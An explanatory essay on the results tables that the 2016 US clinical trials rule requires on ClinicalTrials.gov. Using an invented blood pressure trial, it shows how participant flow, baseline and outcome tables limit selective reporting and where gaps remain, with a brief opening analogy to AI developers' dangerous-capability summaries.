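# The results tables required by the 2016 US clinical trials rule, and what AI dangerous-capability summaries could borrow from them

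## Why the law asks for tables of trial results

ClinicalTrials.gov is a public website where companies, universities and other bodies that test medical treatments on people describe their trials and later post the results. The National Library of Medicine, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), opened it in February 2000. Posting is now a legal duty for many trials, and the details are set out in a federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 11 (the "2016 rule"), which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published in September 2016 and which took effect in January 2017. Whoever is responsible for such a trial must file tables of results showing how many people started and finished, what they were like at the start, how they fared on each measurement, and what harm came to them. The rule does not require a written account of what the numbers mean.

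A dangerous-capability summary is an AI developer's public account of tests for whether a model could help cause catastrophic harm. It is comparable to a trial record because AI developers, like drug companies, often test their own products and choose what to publish about the results. Medicine has nearly two decades of experience with laws that limit that choice.

### What researchers fix in advance

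In a controlled trial, researchers give some people a treatment and compare their results with those of others who get a different treatment, a dummy pill (a placebo) or nothing. Each group that gets the same treatment is called an arm. Researchers usually assign people to arms at random, so that the arms differ in little besides the treatment.

The legal meaning of "controlled" is wider. The government's online edition of the regulation, eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), counts even a single-arm trial as controlled if it has a prespecified outcome measure, because researchers can compare participants with their own condition at the start. HHS had asked the public for examples of single-arm trials that would not fit this definition and received none, according to the NIH officials Zarin, Tse and colleagues (2016) in *Trial Reporting in ClinicalTrials.gov*.

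An outcome measure is a measurement researchers use to judge the effect of a treatment. In an invented trial of a blood pressure drug, with 200 people on the drug and 200 on placebo, it might be the change in blood pressure between the start and three months. The measure is prespecified if the researchers wrote it down before they knew the results. The primary outcome measure is the most important one, and researchers usually use it to calculate how many participants they need. Secondary outcome measures are less important. The statistical analysis plan is the document in which researchers set out beforehand how they will analyse the data, including which participants to count, which test to run, and what to do when someone misses a visit.

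Part of the reason for writing all this down first is arithmetic. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Suppose the drug does nothing and the researchers test ten independent outcomes. The probability that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With twenty outcomes, it is about 64%. If readers see only the significant result, they cannot tell it from a real effect and don't know to discount it for the other outcomes tested.

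### Forms of selective reporting

Selective reporting means choosing what to report, or how to report it, based on the results. Sponsors can do this. HHS's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), which contains the 2016 rule and the department's reasons for it, also points to journals, whose editors may pass over manuscripts they find less interesting.

The bluntest form of selective reporting is to leave out a whole trial. If a company tests a drug in four trials and publishes only the two that went well, the overall picture may be false even if every sentence in both articles is true. Trials of products that never reach the market are especially likely to go unreported, because a company has little reason to write up results too weak to support an application. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines and devices in the United States,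 found that 29.6% of the trials that very probably come under the reporting law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov (FDA 2026). The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accuses companies of suppressing bad news, but the percentage alone doesn't show why the results are missing. One company, Duchesnay, tested Diclegis, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, in pregnant adolescents. It entered results into the filing system as late as June 2022 but never completed the submission, according to a letter the FDA sent the company in March 2026.

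Outcome switching happens in trials that are published. In the blood pressure example, the drug might do no better than placebo at three months but look good at six weeks. The researchers then present the six-week result as the primary outcome and drop or demote the three-month one without saying so. Readers can catch the switch only if they have access to the original plan, and HHS lists detecting such switches as one use of public registration.

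A sponsor can also keep the same outcome but report it for only some of the participants. Suppose 40 of the 200 participants on the drug stop taking it because it makes them dizzy, and their blood pressure does not change, while the other 160 show an average fall of 10 mm Hg. The average fall across all 200 is 8 mm Hg. An article that covers only the 160 who kept taking the drug overstates what a doctor can expect from prescribing it. Reporting only another favourable subset, such as women or people under 60, also overstates the effect if the researchers choose it after looking at the data.

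After settling the outcome and the participants, researchers still have to choose an analysis. They can compare the average change in each arm, or count the participants whose blood pressure fell by more than 5 mm Hg. They can fill in missing readings by several methods, and they can choose whether to adjust for age. Any one of these choices may be defensible, but it is a problem if researchers try several and report whichever gives the most favourable answer.

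Missing harms can be harder to notice, because most trials set out to measure benefit. An article may describe the drug as well tolerated without mentioning that participants felt dizzy, or report only the events that the investigators attributed to the drug. The posted record cannot be limited to those events, because the law defines an adverse event as any unfavourable medical occurrence during a person's participation, whether or not anyone considers it related to the trial.

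### From the 2007 statute to the 2016 rule

Congress ordered the creation of the registry in 1997. For its first years, the registry listed trials without their results. Section 801 of the FDA Amendments Act of 27 September 2007 (FDAAA) widened the range of trials that sponsors must register and, for the first time, required them to post results.

The requirements took effect in stages, beginning with registration on the new terms in December 2007. The results database opened on 27 September 2008. Zarin and colleagues note that no structured public database of trial results existed anywhere to serve as a model. Congress had also told HHS to write regulations on adverse events, and the statute included requirements that would apply if no regulations appeared by 27 September 2009. HHS missed the deadline, so tables of serious and frequent adverse events became mandatory that day.

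The fuller regulation took seven more years. HHS published a proposal on 21 November 2014 and accepted comments until 23 March 2015. It received nearly 900, but about 60% were almost identical letters of support, and only about 100 were distinct comments on specific proposals.

The sharpest dispute was over products that the FDA had not approved. Drug and device makers argued that posting results for these would expose confidential information and weaken the incentive to invest. Some commenters wanted the duty to cover only products that companies had abandoned, while others wanted to post a few key outcomes, or redacted results, before approval. HHS rejected all of these proposals. If the duty covered only abandoned products, results could stay hidden for years, because only the company knows when it has given up on a product, and companies often suspend development and resume it later.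 Posting only some outcomes would itself be selective reporting. HHS also replied that the objectors had not explained how summary tables could contain trade secrets. It did give companies a longer deadline for products still in development.

The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 21 September 2016 and took effect on 18 January 2017, and responsible parties had a further 90 days to comply. HHS's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2024) amended the rule in December 2024, but only to update a web address. The eCFR text of 4 June 2026 shows no other change to the provisions on who files and in what format, and news reports since then mention none.

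### How a posted record comes together

Every trial has exactly one responsible party, which is the sponsor unless the sponsor gives that role to the principal investigator, the scientist in charge of the study. An investigator can take the role only if he or she conducts the trial, controls its data and has the right to publish the results. The rule covers most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices that have some connection with the United States, such as a site there. It excludes phase 1 trials, which are the earliest tests of a drug in people, and small feasibility studies of devices.

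The responsible party registers the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, describing its design, eligibility criteria and outcome measures. The results are due within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data for the primary outcome measure. A company that is still developing the product, or is seeking approval for a new use, can get up to two more years by certifying this. A trial with a primary completion date in January 2027 can therefore lawfully have no public results until about January 2030. The responsible party submits the results as tables of participant flow, baseline characteristics, outcome measures and adverse events, along with the trial's protocol (its written plan) and statistical analysis plan.

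NIH staff then check the submission for errors and gaps, such as an outcome with no measurement scale or, in an example from Zarin and colleagues, participants with a mean age of 624 years. Before the rule, NIH held back a faulty record until the responsible party had corrected it. Now it posts every submission within 30 days, with a disclaimer if problems remain. The law bans false or misleading entries, but nobody in government verifies that the trial was sound or that the figures are true, so the tables depend on the responsible party's honesty. The rule also does not dictate what researchers must measure, so the tables omit any harm that nobody recorded.

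The statute already contained much of this framework. HHS made the following additions:

| Subject | Duty under the statute | Addition in the 2016 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved products | Results only for products with FDA approval for at least one use | Results for covered trials whatever the product's approval status |
| Baseline characteristics | A table of demographic and baseline data | Race or ethnic group, and other baseline measures that enter the analysis of a primary outcome, if researchers collected them |
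| Outcome measures | Primary and secondary outcome measures | A defined level of detail, starting with the measure, the metric and the time point at registration |
| Adverse events | Tables of serious and of other frequent events | The period and method of collection, and deaths from any cause in each arm, if researchers collected them |
| Trial documents | None | The full protocol and statistical analysis plan, with approved amendments |

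HHS did not propose requiring the protocol in 2014, but added the requirement in response to public comments. Supporters pointed out that journal editors receive manuscripts whose outcomes do not match the registered ones, and that filing the protocol would take little extra work because the document already exists. Opponents worried that filing it would expose trade secrets. HHS lets responsible parties redact these, except for details they must report elsewhere in the record. Because the protocol is due only with the results, an outsider may have to wait until then to compare the full plan with the registration.

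The FDA sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026). But the agency's earlier list of eight notices, on its *ClinicalTrials.gov* page, shows no fines.

### Why HHS declined to require summaries in prose

Under FDAAA, HHS was to require two written summaries of each trial alongside the tables, one technical and one in plain language for patients, if it determined that such summaries could avoid being misleading or promotional. HHS took this to mean that responsible parties would have to meet that standard consistently, and it doubted that they could. A short summary of a single trial may not give a patient enough context to judge what the result means for treatment. Many trials also have a long list of outcome measures and adverse events, and anyone who condenses them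 into a few paragraphs has to choose which to include.

Commenters disagreed about whether to require lay summaries. Some said ordinary readers cannot follow technical results and need a lay version, and suggested official templates, peer review or independent medical writers. Others doubted that sponsors could write about their own products without promoting them, and thought reviews of all the evidence would guide the public better than an account of one trial. No commenter offered a way to find out whether neutral summaries are feasible, so HHS declined to require them until further research had answered that question.

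The department found no evidence that sponsors' summaries could reliably avoid misleading people, but it did not establish that they do mislead people. It placed the burden of proof on the summaries. Lay readers are worse off as a result, with little in exchange beyond links to related material and any consent forms that responsible parties choose to post. Still, there is a good argument for requiring tables alone where omissions are concerned. If a record lists six registered outcomes and gives results for five, readers can see the gap, whereas a paragraph about five outcomes reads as if it were complete. The argument is weaker against a misleading choice of analysis, which can appear in a table as easily as in a sentence.

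The question of summaries came up again in August 2026, when NIH (2026) asked for comments on a draft policy that would make it standard practice to share summary results with study participants. The policy would not add prose to the posted record.

Zarin and colleagues call the required contents a "floor", the basic information readers need to understand a trial's results. A responsible party may file early, give more detail than the law requires, or post trials that the law does not cover. Reporting exploratory outcome measures, those with no prespecified analysis plan, is also optional, so a company can omit an exploratory result it dislikes without breaking the rule.

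## Participant flow and baseline tables

The participant flow table shows how many people started and finished a trial in each arm, and the baseline table describes them before treatment. Neither table reports how well the treatment worked, but they limit selective reporting because readers can compare the number of people included in each average or percentage in the rest of the record with the number the researchers assigned to each arm.

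The invented blood pressure trial, with fuller figures, can illustrate both tables. In it, 420 people agree to take part. They all take a placebo for the first two weeks, called a run-in, and 20 of them leave. The researchers then randomly assign 200 of the remaining 400 to the drug and 200 to placebo, and follow them for three months. On the drug, 160 people finish and 40 do not: 22 leave because of an adverse event such as dizziness, 8 lose contact with the clinic, 4 leave because the drug isn't working, and 6 withdraw for their own reasons. On placebo, 180 people finish and 20 do not: 4 leave because of an adverse event, 7 lose contact, 6 leave because the treatment isn't working, and 3 withdraw.

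### Counting people in and out

In 2007 Congress asked for a table of how many patients dropped out of a trial and how many were excluded from the analysis, according to the National Library of Medicine's training slides, *Participant Flow Introduction* (2021). Under the 2016 rule, HHS requires the number of people who started the trial in each arm and the number who completed it, so readers can subtract to find the number who dropped out. The number of people analysed appears separately, with each outcome.

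The flow table has a column for each arm, with a title and a brief description of the treatment. An arm is by definition a group that the protocol sets out in advance, so a sponsor can't easily change the columns after seeing the results. The official *Participant Flow Checklist* (2017) also warns against counting the same person in more than one column. Some trials assign something other than people. In a trial that treats one eye with a drug and the other with a placebo, for example, the responsible party reports the number of eyes as well as participants.

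Events between enrolment and assignment go in a text field of up to 500 characters. The 2016 rule made this once-optional field compulsory for any trial with significant events at that stage, according to *Changes from Current Practice Described in the Final Rule* (2016), a ClinicalTrials.gov summary. For the invented trial, the entry might be "20 of 420 enrolled participants left during a two-week placebo run-in."

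This entry is hard to avoid because the registration part of the record gives the total enrolment, here 420. That total must match the number who started the first stage of the trial, or the responsible party must explain the difference, according to *What if more participants were enrolled than actually started a clinical trial?* (2020), guidance for researchers from the University of Colorado's medical campus, CU Anschutz. The two arms here add up to 400, so the record has to account for 20 people.

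Within 30 days of the primary completion date, the responsible party also has to confirm that date and enter the actual number enrolled. The results are due at least eleven months after that deadline. A sponsor who later wanted to report a smaller total would have to change a number already on file.

The flow table can be split into periods, which are stages of the trial. Many trials need only one, which is titled "Overall Study" by default. A crossover trial, in which each participant takes two treatments one after the other, needs at least two. *"Basic Results" Data Element Definitions (DRAFT)*, an early set of official instructions, gives an example in which some participants take sertraline, an antidepressant, and then placebo, while others take them in the reverse order. If each order of treatment has its own column, each participant stays in one column throughout.

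Every period needs two counts, Started and Completed. In the first period, Started is the number of people assigned to the arm, including any who never took a dose. Responsible parties can add other milestones between the two. *Participant Flow Module* (2012), from a ClinicalTrials.gov training workshop, suggests one for the number of people who received their assigned treatment.

The filing system then subtracts Completed from Started and displays the difference as Not Completed, so nobody can leave the number of dropouts blank. It does this only within a period, however. If 170 people complete one period and 165 start the next, readers have to notice the missing five themselves.

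Reasons for leaving are optional. The form offers eight: adverse event, death, lack of efficacy, lost to follow-up, physician decision, pregnancy, protocol violation and withdrawal by the participant. There is also "Other", with a description of up to 100 characters. A responsible party who gives any reasons has to account for everyone in the Not Completed row. The invented trial's table looks like this:

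| Row | Drug | Placebo | Status of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 200 | 200 | Required |
| Completed | 160 | 180 | Required |
| Not Completed | 40 | 20 | Calculated by the system |
| Adverse event | 22 | 4 | Optional |
| Lost to follow-up | 8 | 7 | Optional |
| Lack of efficacy | 4 | 6 | Optional |
| Withdrawal by participant | 6 | 3 | Optional |

### What happens to a vanishing dropout

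The required rows show that 20% of the people on the drug did not finish, against 10% on placebo. The optional rows show that 11% of the drug arm left because of adverse events, against 2% of the placebo arm. That difference accounts for 18 of the drug arm's 20 extra dropouts. Readers have to make this comparison themselves, but they have the numbers to do it.

Suppose the sponsor has published an article that covers only the 160 and 180 people who finished, and wants the posted record to match. It could enter 160 and 180 as both Started and Completed, and the system would then show no dropouts. But the arms would add up to 340, which is 80 short of the enrolment figure, and only 20 people left before assignment. To account for the other 60, the sponsor would have to state that they also left before assignment. The law forbids such a false entry, though leaving 60 people out of a journal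 article may be legal.

Responsible parties file through the Protocol Registration and Results System (PRS), which helps with this kind of checking. The newer version marks a faulty cell in the flow table with an icon and an error message, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *Advancing Modernized PRS Features* (2025). NLM aims to retire the older version's results pages in 2027, according to the Bulletin's *Phasing Out the Classic PRS* (2026).

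Arithmetic checks cannot detect false numbers that add up. If the sponsor reported that 175 participants on the drug completed the trial instead of 160, and reduced the dropouts listed by reason to 25, every total would agree. But the checks prevent a sponsor from hiding dropouts by simply leaving them out. It would have to deliberately enter false numbers, which would probably deter a company with lawyers and several people handling the data.

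An honest sponsor also has some latitude in deciding who counts as "Completed." The form describes this as the number of participants at the end of the period, without saying that they must still be taking the treatment. Someone who stops taking the drug after a week because of dizziness but returns for the three-month measurement could count as completed. A milestone for participants still on treatment at three months would show the difference, but sponsors don't have to include one.

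### Describing people at the start

Even with random assignment, chance can put more older or sicker people in one arm. The baseline table lets readers look for such differences. It also shows who took part, which matters to a doctor whose patients are mostly over 75.

HHS requires every baseline table to include age and sex, as well as race and ethnicity if the protocol called for collecting them. If it did not, the form has an entry for recording that. The table must also include any other baseline measure used to analyze a primary outcome. In the invented trial, the researchers need the starting blood pressure values to calculate the change, so the table must include them. If they also adjusted the result for kidney function, they would have to add a row for it.

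Each measure needs a unit and a type, such as a count, a mean or a median. A mean or median also needs a measure of spread, for example the standard deviation, which is larger when people differ more from the average. Age can be a mean, or the number of people in each age band. The responsible party gives every value for each arm and for the whole trial. With invented values, the table might read:

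| Characteristic | Drug | Placebo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants measured | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Age in years, mean (standard deviation) | 59 (10) | 58 (10) | 58.5 (10) |
| Sex: female | 92 | 96 | 188 |
| Sex: male | 108 | 104 | 212 |
| Race: Asian | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| Race: Black or African American | 50 | 46 | 96 |
| Race: White | 128 | 133 | 261 |
| Race: other or not reported | 8 | 9 | 17 |
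| Ethnicity: Hispanic or Latino | 30 | 34 | 64 |
| Ethnicity: not Hispanic or Latino | 166 | 161 | 327 |
| Ethnicity: not reported | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Systolic blood pressure in mm Hg, mean (standard deviation) | 152 (12) | 151 (12) | 151.5 (12) |

The first row is the most useful for detecting selective reporting. If the number of people measured differs from the number assigned, the responsible party must briefly explain why. *Changes from Current Practice Described in the Final Rule* records that this explanation was optional before the 2016 rule. A single measure can also have its own number. If the clinics had recorded the age of only 195 people on the drug, the responsible party would enter 195 beside that measure.

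### A quietly redefined population

Suppose the 40 people who left the drug arm had a mean age of 67 years and a mean blood pressure of 160 mm Hg. The 160 who stayed would then average 57 years and 150 mm Hg. Suppose also that the 20 who left the placebo arm were similar to those who stayed. A baseline table limited to people who finished would show means of 57 years and 150 mm Hg in the drug arm, and 58 years and 151 mm Hg in the placebo arm.

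That table looks as well balanced as the complete one. A reader who saw only the averages would have no reason to suspect that a fifth of the drug arm was missing, or that the missing people had the highest blood pressure. The participant counts show that people are missing. If the flow table has 200 people starting and the baseline table covers 160, the sponsor can still describe only the smaller group, but the record must contain an explanation, such as "participants who completed three months of treatment".

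The rule requires the sponsor only to explain the difference, not to justify the smaller population or supply a second table covering everyone. Even the full table gives no separate averages for the people who left. HHS does not require data on individual patients, so readers of the posted record could learn that 40 people had left without learning that they were older and had higher blood pressure.

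Baseline tables, unlike flow tables, can also replace the original arms with comparison groups, which are any groupings that researchers use or may use to analyse the results. In a trial with a low dose, a high dose and a placebo, the sponsor could combine the two doses into one column. There may be good reasons for this, but it could hide a difference between the doses. The column's description should explain how the sponsor formed the group, and readers can check the total against the flow table, which still shows each dose separately.

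The rule allows a bigger omission among the baseline measures. Suppose the researchers asked everyone about smoking and found 40 smokers in the drug arm and 60 in the placebo arm. The sponsor need not report this if the analysis of the primary outcome doesn't use smoking. The table can therefore leave out an imbalance that the researchers perhaps should have adjusted for, even though it must include the measures they did adjust for.

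### Reasons that nobody has to give

The 2016 rule made several optional fields compulsory but left reasons for leaving a trial optional. The *Participant Flow Template* (2012) already had rows for the standard reasons and let users add as many "Other" rows as they needed, and that year's training material recommended giving reasons as best practice. A sponsor who dislikes the breakdown in the invented trial can lawfully leave it out. Readers would then see that 40 participants dropped out of one arm and 20 out of the other, but not how many left because of adverse events (22 and 4).

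A sponsor who does give reasons has some choice in how to classify them. Someone who feels dizzy and asks to leave the trial could fall under "adverse event" or "withdrawal by participant", and the form accepts only one reason for each person. If the sponsor moved 15 of the 22 people from the adverse event row to the withdrawal row, the drug arm would show 7 adverse events and 21 withdrawals, and the reasons would still add up to 40. A reader might wonder why 21 people withdrew from the drug arm and only 3 from the placebo arm, but the sponsor could make the pattern harder to see by spreading the withdrawals over several "Other" rows, with labels such as "personal reasons" or "schedule".

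The forced total is therefore a much better safeguard for the number of dropouts than for the reasons they left. Making reasons compulsory would close the simplest gap, but people would still have to decide which reason applied. A rule in the protocol might help, for example that any departure after a recorded symptom is attributed to an adverse event.

### People who leave before assignment

The flow table is weakest at its beginning. Suppose everyone had taken the drug instead of a placebo during the two-week run-in, and the 20 people who left did so because it made them dizzy. The trial would then assign only people who had already tolerated the drug for two weeks. If the figures after assignment were the same, the table would still show 22 of 200 people (11%) leaving the drug arm because of an adverse event. With the run-in included, a new patient's chance of leaving for that reason would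 be 20/420 + (400/420 × 0.11), or about 15%.

This would appear in the flow table only in the text about events before assignment. A careful responsible party would write that 20 people left because of dizziness while taking the drug, but a less careful one might write only that 20 people "did not continue after the run-in". Readers could work out the number from the enrolment figure in either case, but they would learn the reason only if the text gave it, because this stage has no rows for reasons and no total that they must match.

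People turned away even earlier may not appear at all. Under the definition HHS uses, people who are screened for eligibility but don't take part are not enrolled, unless the protocol counts them as enrolled. If the researchers had screened 1,000 people to find their 420, the other 580 could be missing from the record. The published eligibility criteria would give some idea of who they were, but wouldn't show how many failed each criterion.

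The boundary between screening and taking part can also be unclear. A sponsor could hardly call two weeks on the drug screening, since people who have agreed to join and are receiving it are plainly taking part. But if the two weeks consisted only of repeated blood pressure readings, the sponsor might reasonably call them screening and report an enrolment of 400. That figure would match the number who started, so there would be no gap in the counts to prompt an explanation of the 20 who left.

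## Outcome and statistical analysis tables

The outcome tables report how well the treatment worked. Sponsors have more choice here than in counting participants, because the same readings can produce many different averages and percentages. The 2016 rule narrows that choice by requiring the responsible party to register a description of each primary and secondary outcome near the start of the trial, and later to submit the figures with the results and state how many people they cover.

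### From "blood pressure" to one number

"Blood pressure" is only a subject area, or domain. To report a single figure, researchers also have to choose a specific measurement, such as systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading). They need a metric, such as the change since the start of the trial, a time point, and a method of aggregation, such as a mean, to combine many people's readings.

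Suppose the clinics in the invented trial record both systolic and diastolic pressure, and do so both with a cuff during visits and with a portable monitor over 24 hours. That makes four measurements. For each one, the researchers could report the reading itself, the change since the start or the percentage change. They take readings at six weeks and at three months. They could summarise any of these as a mean, as a median, or as the share of participants who pass a cut-off, such as a fall of more than 5 mm Hg. A sponsor that registered only "blood pressure" could therefore choose among 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 results. Each further detail reduces the number:

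| Detail added | Entry in the invented trial | Results still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Blood pressure | 72 |
| Specific measurement | Systolic pressure, by cuff in the clinic | 18 |
| Metric | Change since the start | 6 |
| Time point | Three months | 3 |
| Method of aggregation | Mean | 1 |

If the 72 results were independent, a useless drug would produce at least one statistically significant result about 98% of the time. The results are correlated because they all come from the same people, so the true probability is lower, but it is still well above the 5% a reader would assume. With only three results to choose from, the probability cannot exceed 15%.

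### What sponsors must settle at registration

HHS requires sponsors to register the name, metric and time point of each primary and secondary outcome measure. According to Zarin and colleagues, sponsors don't have to give the method of aggregation until they submit results, though they may give it earlier. A sponsor could therefore register everything in the table except the last row and choose among the remaining three results after seeing the data.

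The boundary between metric and aggregation is not entirely clear. In explaining the rule, HHS gives "mean value of systolic blood pressure" as an example of a metric, so a sponsor following this example would commit to the mean at registration. The same example names the measure only as "systolic blood pressure", without mentioning a cuff or a monitor. A sponsor that specified neither the instrument nor the aggregation would still have six results to choose from.

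HHS treats each combination of metric and time point as a separate outcome measure. Researchers who want to report a change at both six weeks and three months must register two outcomes. The department reasoned that without this detail nobody could tell similar measures apart or check that the sponsor had reported all of them as planned. With a detailed entry, any later change to the outcome also appears as an update to the record.

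One commenter wanted sponsors to state at registration whether they were testing for superiority, equivalence or non-inferiority. In a non-inferiority test, researchers ask whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. HHS agreed that the information was useful but decided that having it at registration did not justify the burden, so sponsors only have to report the margin with the results. A sponsor could therefore choose the margin after seeing the data. If a new blood pressure drug turned out to be 4 mm Hg less effective than an old one, the sponsor would have a reason to prefer a margin of 5 to a margin of 3. To find out when the sponsor chose the margin, readers have to check the protocol or the statistical analysis plan.

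Registered outcomes have become much more specific over the years. The National Library of Medicine's *Outcome Measures and Statistical Analyses* (2024), a set of training slides, compares two analyses of primary outcomes:

| Most specific detail given | 2011 analysis (100 outcomes) | 2017 analysis (101 outcomes) |
|---|---|---|
| Domain only | 36% | 0% |
| Specific measurement | 25% | 12% |
| Metric | 26% | 43% |
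| Method of aggregation | 13% | 45% |
| Also gave a specific time frame | 63% | 94% |

In the earlier analysis, 61% of the outcomes lacked the metric that the rule requires, compared with 12% in the later one. Each analysis covered about 100 outcomes, so the percentages are rough. The rule probably explains little of the drop, because it took effect only in January 2017. More than half of the outcomes in the later analysis still did not specify the method of aggregation, an omission the rule still allows.

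### The fields of an outcome table

Section 11.48(a)(3) of the rule lists what the responsible party must file for each outcome. The table's columns are arms or comparison groups. As with the baseline table, a sponsor can regroup participants, but HHS generally expects the columns to cover all the arms, with enough detail for readers to see how the sponsor formed any new groups.

Each outcome has one of four labels: primary, secondary, other prespecified, or post hoc. "Other prespecified" measures are those the researchers planned but ranked below the secondary ones, and "post hoc" measures are those they thought of later. Only primary and secondary outcomes are compulsory. A sponsor that volunteers an extra result must use one of the other two labels to show whether it planned the measure in advance.

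The responsible party also enters the number of participants analysed in each arm. If that differs from the number assigned, the party must briefly explain why. HHS gives the example of people who drop out before the researchers assess the outcome. The National Library of Medicine recommends a separate outcome entry for each time point, so that each has its own count. In the invented trial, 185 people on the drug might have a reading at six weeks and only 160 at three months, so a single count would be wrong for one of the two.

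The sponsor must now state the measure type, which is the method of aggregation, by choosing from a fixed list that includes the mean, the median and several specialised averages. HHS added "count of participants" to the list because sponsors had been using "number" for both counts and percentages. The list has no "other" option because fixed choices make trials easier to compare and let the system prompt for missing values. For instance, a sponsor that selects an interquartile range must supply both ends.

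As in the baseline table, a mean or median in the outcome table needs a measure of dispersion, or spread, but here the sponsor can instead give a measure of precision, which describes how uncertain the average is. If the change in blood pressure has a standard deviation of 12 mm Hg among 160 people, the standard error of the mean, which is a measure of precision, is 12/√160, or about 0.95. A reader who mistook 0.95 for the standard deviation would wrongly conclude that nearly everyone on the drug had improved by about the same amount. The form prevents this mistake by requiring the sponsor to name the measure. The sponsor must also give a single unit for each outcome.

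These fields can reduce complicated data to a few numbers. The National Library of Medicine illustrates this with a 52-week trial of rituximab, an antibody drug. At the end, 12.4% of the rituximab group had a major clinical response, against 15.9% of the placebo group. The journal article also had a curve showing how long participants went before their disease flared up. For the posted record, the sponsor had to summarize such a curve in figures. One option was the median time to the first flare, which was about four months in both groups. HHS notes that a sponsor could instead report this kind of data as a count, such as the number of people with a response by year five. Both methods are legitimate, but they can give different impressions of the same curve.

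If a trial stops early and nobody collected data for an outcome, the responsible party still has to list that outcome, enter zero for the number analysed and explain why. If the trial enrolled far fewer people than planned, the sponsor must post whatever outcome data it has, although HHS does not expect a statistical analysis. HHS wanted the public to be able to see what had happened to the people who took part.

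Some outcomes may also be blank for a while because their follow-up is longer. If researchers are still collecting data for a secondary outcome after the primary completion date, its results are generally due a year after they finish. Readers who find a secondary outcome blank can check the dates before suspecting that the sponsor has hidden something.

### Two results from the same readings

In a new set of results for the invented trial, the primary outcome is the mean change in systolic pressure at three months. As before, 160 of the 200 people on the drug finish, and 180 of the 200 on placebo. Among those who finish, systolic pressure falls by an average of 12 mm Hg on the drug and 6 mm Hg on placebo, a difference of 6 mm Hg.

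The researchers could instead include everyone they assigned and count the dropouts as unchanged. The average fall on the drug is then 12 × 160/200 = 9.6 mm Hg, and on placebo 6 × 180/200 = 5.4. The difference shrinks to 4.2, which is 30% smaller. If the standard deviation among finishers is 12 in both arms, the two versions look like this in the posted record:

| Field | Finishers only | Dropouts counted as unchanged |
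|---|---|---|
| Number analysed, drug | 160 | 200 |
| Number analysed, placebo | 180 | 200 |
| Reason for shortfall | "Participants with a three-month reading" | None needed |
| Measure type and unit | Mean, mm Hg | Mean, mm Hg |
| Fall on drug (standard deviation) | 12 (12) | 9.6 (11.8) |
| Fall on placebo (standard deviation) | 6 (12) | 5.4 (11.5) |
| Difference (95% confidence interval) | 6 (3.4 to 8.6) | 4.2 (1.9 to 6.5) |
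| p-value | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |

The number analysed and the reason for any shortfall show whether an average covers all participants or only some of them. The p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing), the measure type and the unit do not. If the outcome table lists 160 people and the participant flow table lists 200, then 40 people are missing from the average. A reader can multiply the reported 12 by 160/200 to get the more cautious figure, which counts those 40 people as zero. This calculation would not work with medians.

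The more cautious analysis is harder to recognise. With 200 people analysed there is no shortfall, so the rule does not require an explanation. A reader could notice that only 160 people completed the trial and suspect that the researchers had filled in the other 40 values, but some of the 40 might have come back for a final reading. The required fields would not show whether the researchers counted the dropouts as unchanged, used their last reading before they left, or estimated what they would have scored, though each method could give a different result.

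The rule's wording adds to the uncertainty because HHS defines the number analysed as the people "for whom an outcome was measured and analyzed." Read literally, that excludes the 40 people whose values the researchers filled in. A sponsor that therefore entered 160 next to an average covering 200 people would mislead readers unless it explained the method in one of the optional text fields.

Counting dropouts as unchanged is an assumption, and 4.2 may not be the true effect, because some of the people who left may have improved before they stopped taking the drug. The figure of 6 has a more serious problem. The researchers assigned people to the arms at random, but side effects led many more people to leave the drug arm, so the finishers are no longer a random selection. The statistical analysis plan should specify which method to use before anyone knows which one favours the drug.

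### Analyses that a sponsor must report

Congress asked for the results of "scientifically appropriate tests" of the primary and secondary outcomes, which left HHS to decide what that meant. Under the rule, a sponsor must report a statistical analysis if it meets any one of three conditions:

- The protocol or the statistical analysis plan specified it in advance, and the researchers carried it out on the outcome data.
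- The sponsor or responsible party made it public before filing the results for the primary outcome.
- The FDA asked for it, it concerns a primary outcome, and the researchers carried it out before the sponsor filed those results.

HHS chose these conditions because, in each case, either the responsible party or the FDA has already treated the analysis as appropriate. A company that makes an analysis public in a press release, journal article or conference abstract has implicitly vouched for it, whether or not HHS agrees that the method is sound. HHS's explanation is inconsistent about secondary outcomes, because one passage limits the second condition to primary outcomes and another extends it to secondary outcomes as well.

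Some commenters objected to the third condition, arguing that analyses the FDA had requested might confuse the public without context or contain confidential commercial information. HHS kept the condition but limited it to primary outcomes, judging that this fairly balanced the burden on sponsors against the value of the information.

For each analysis, the responsible party identifies the arms compared and the type of test. It then gives either a p-value with the name of the statistical procedure, or an estimate of the effect with a confidence interval, if the researchers calculated one. In the invented trial, the p-value alone would satisfy the rule. Readers could subtract one mean from the other to get the difference between the arms, but they would have to calculate the confidence interval themselves.

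All three conditions leave gaps. A sponsor does not have to report a planned analysis it never carried out. It can avoid reporting a new analysis by waiting until after filing to publicise it. It can also leave out any analysis the plan describes as exploratory, even one of the primary outcome.

HHS further limits the requirement to analyses that rely on the summary data in the outcome table, and it states that an analysis of a different population would generally fall outside the requirement. In the completers example, if the sponsor posts the finishers-only table and the FDA has asked for an analysis that counts all 200 people in each arm, the sponsor would generally not have to post the difference of 4.2. HHS reasoned that readers cannot interpret a test without the data behind it. That is true, but it could have required the sponsor to post those data as well.

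The rule requires a label showing whether the researchers planned each outcome, but no such label for analyses. If a sponsor tries a new statistical test after seeing the data and announces the result, the test can appear in the posted record beside the planned one with nothing to distinguish them. HHS lets the sponsor decide whether to add a note. The sponsor also decides whether to report how many other tests the researchers ran and whether they adjusted the p-value for them. This omission is strange, because choosing an analysis after seeing the data can change a result a great deal. Adding one compulsory field alongside the outcome labels would largely fix it.

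### Outcomes that change before the results arrive

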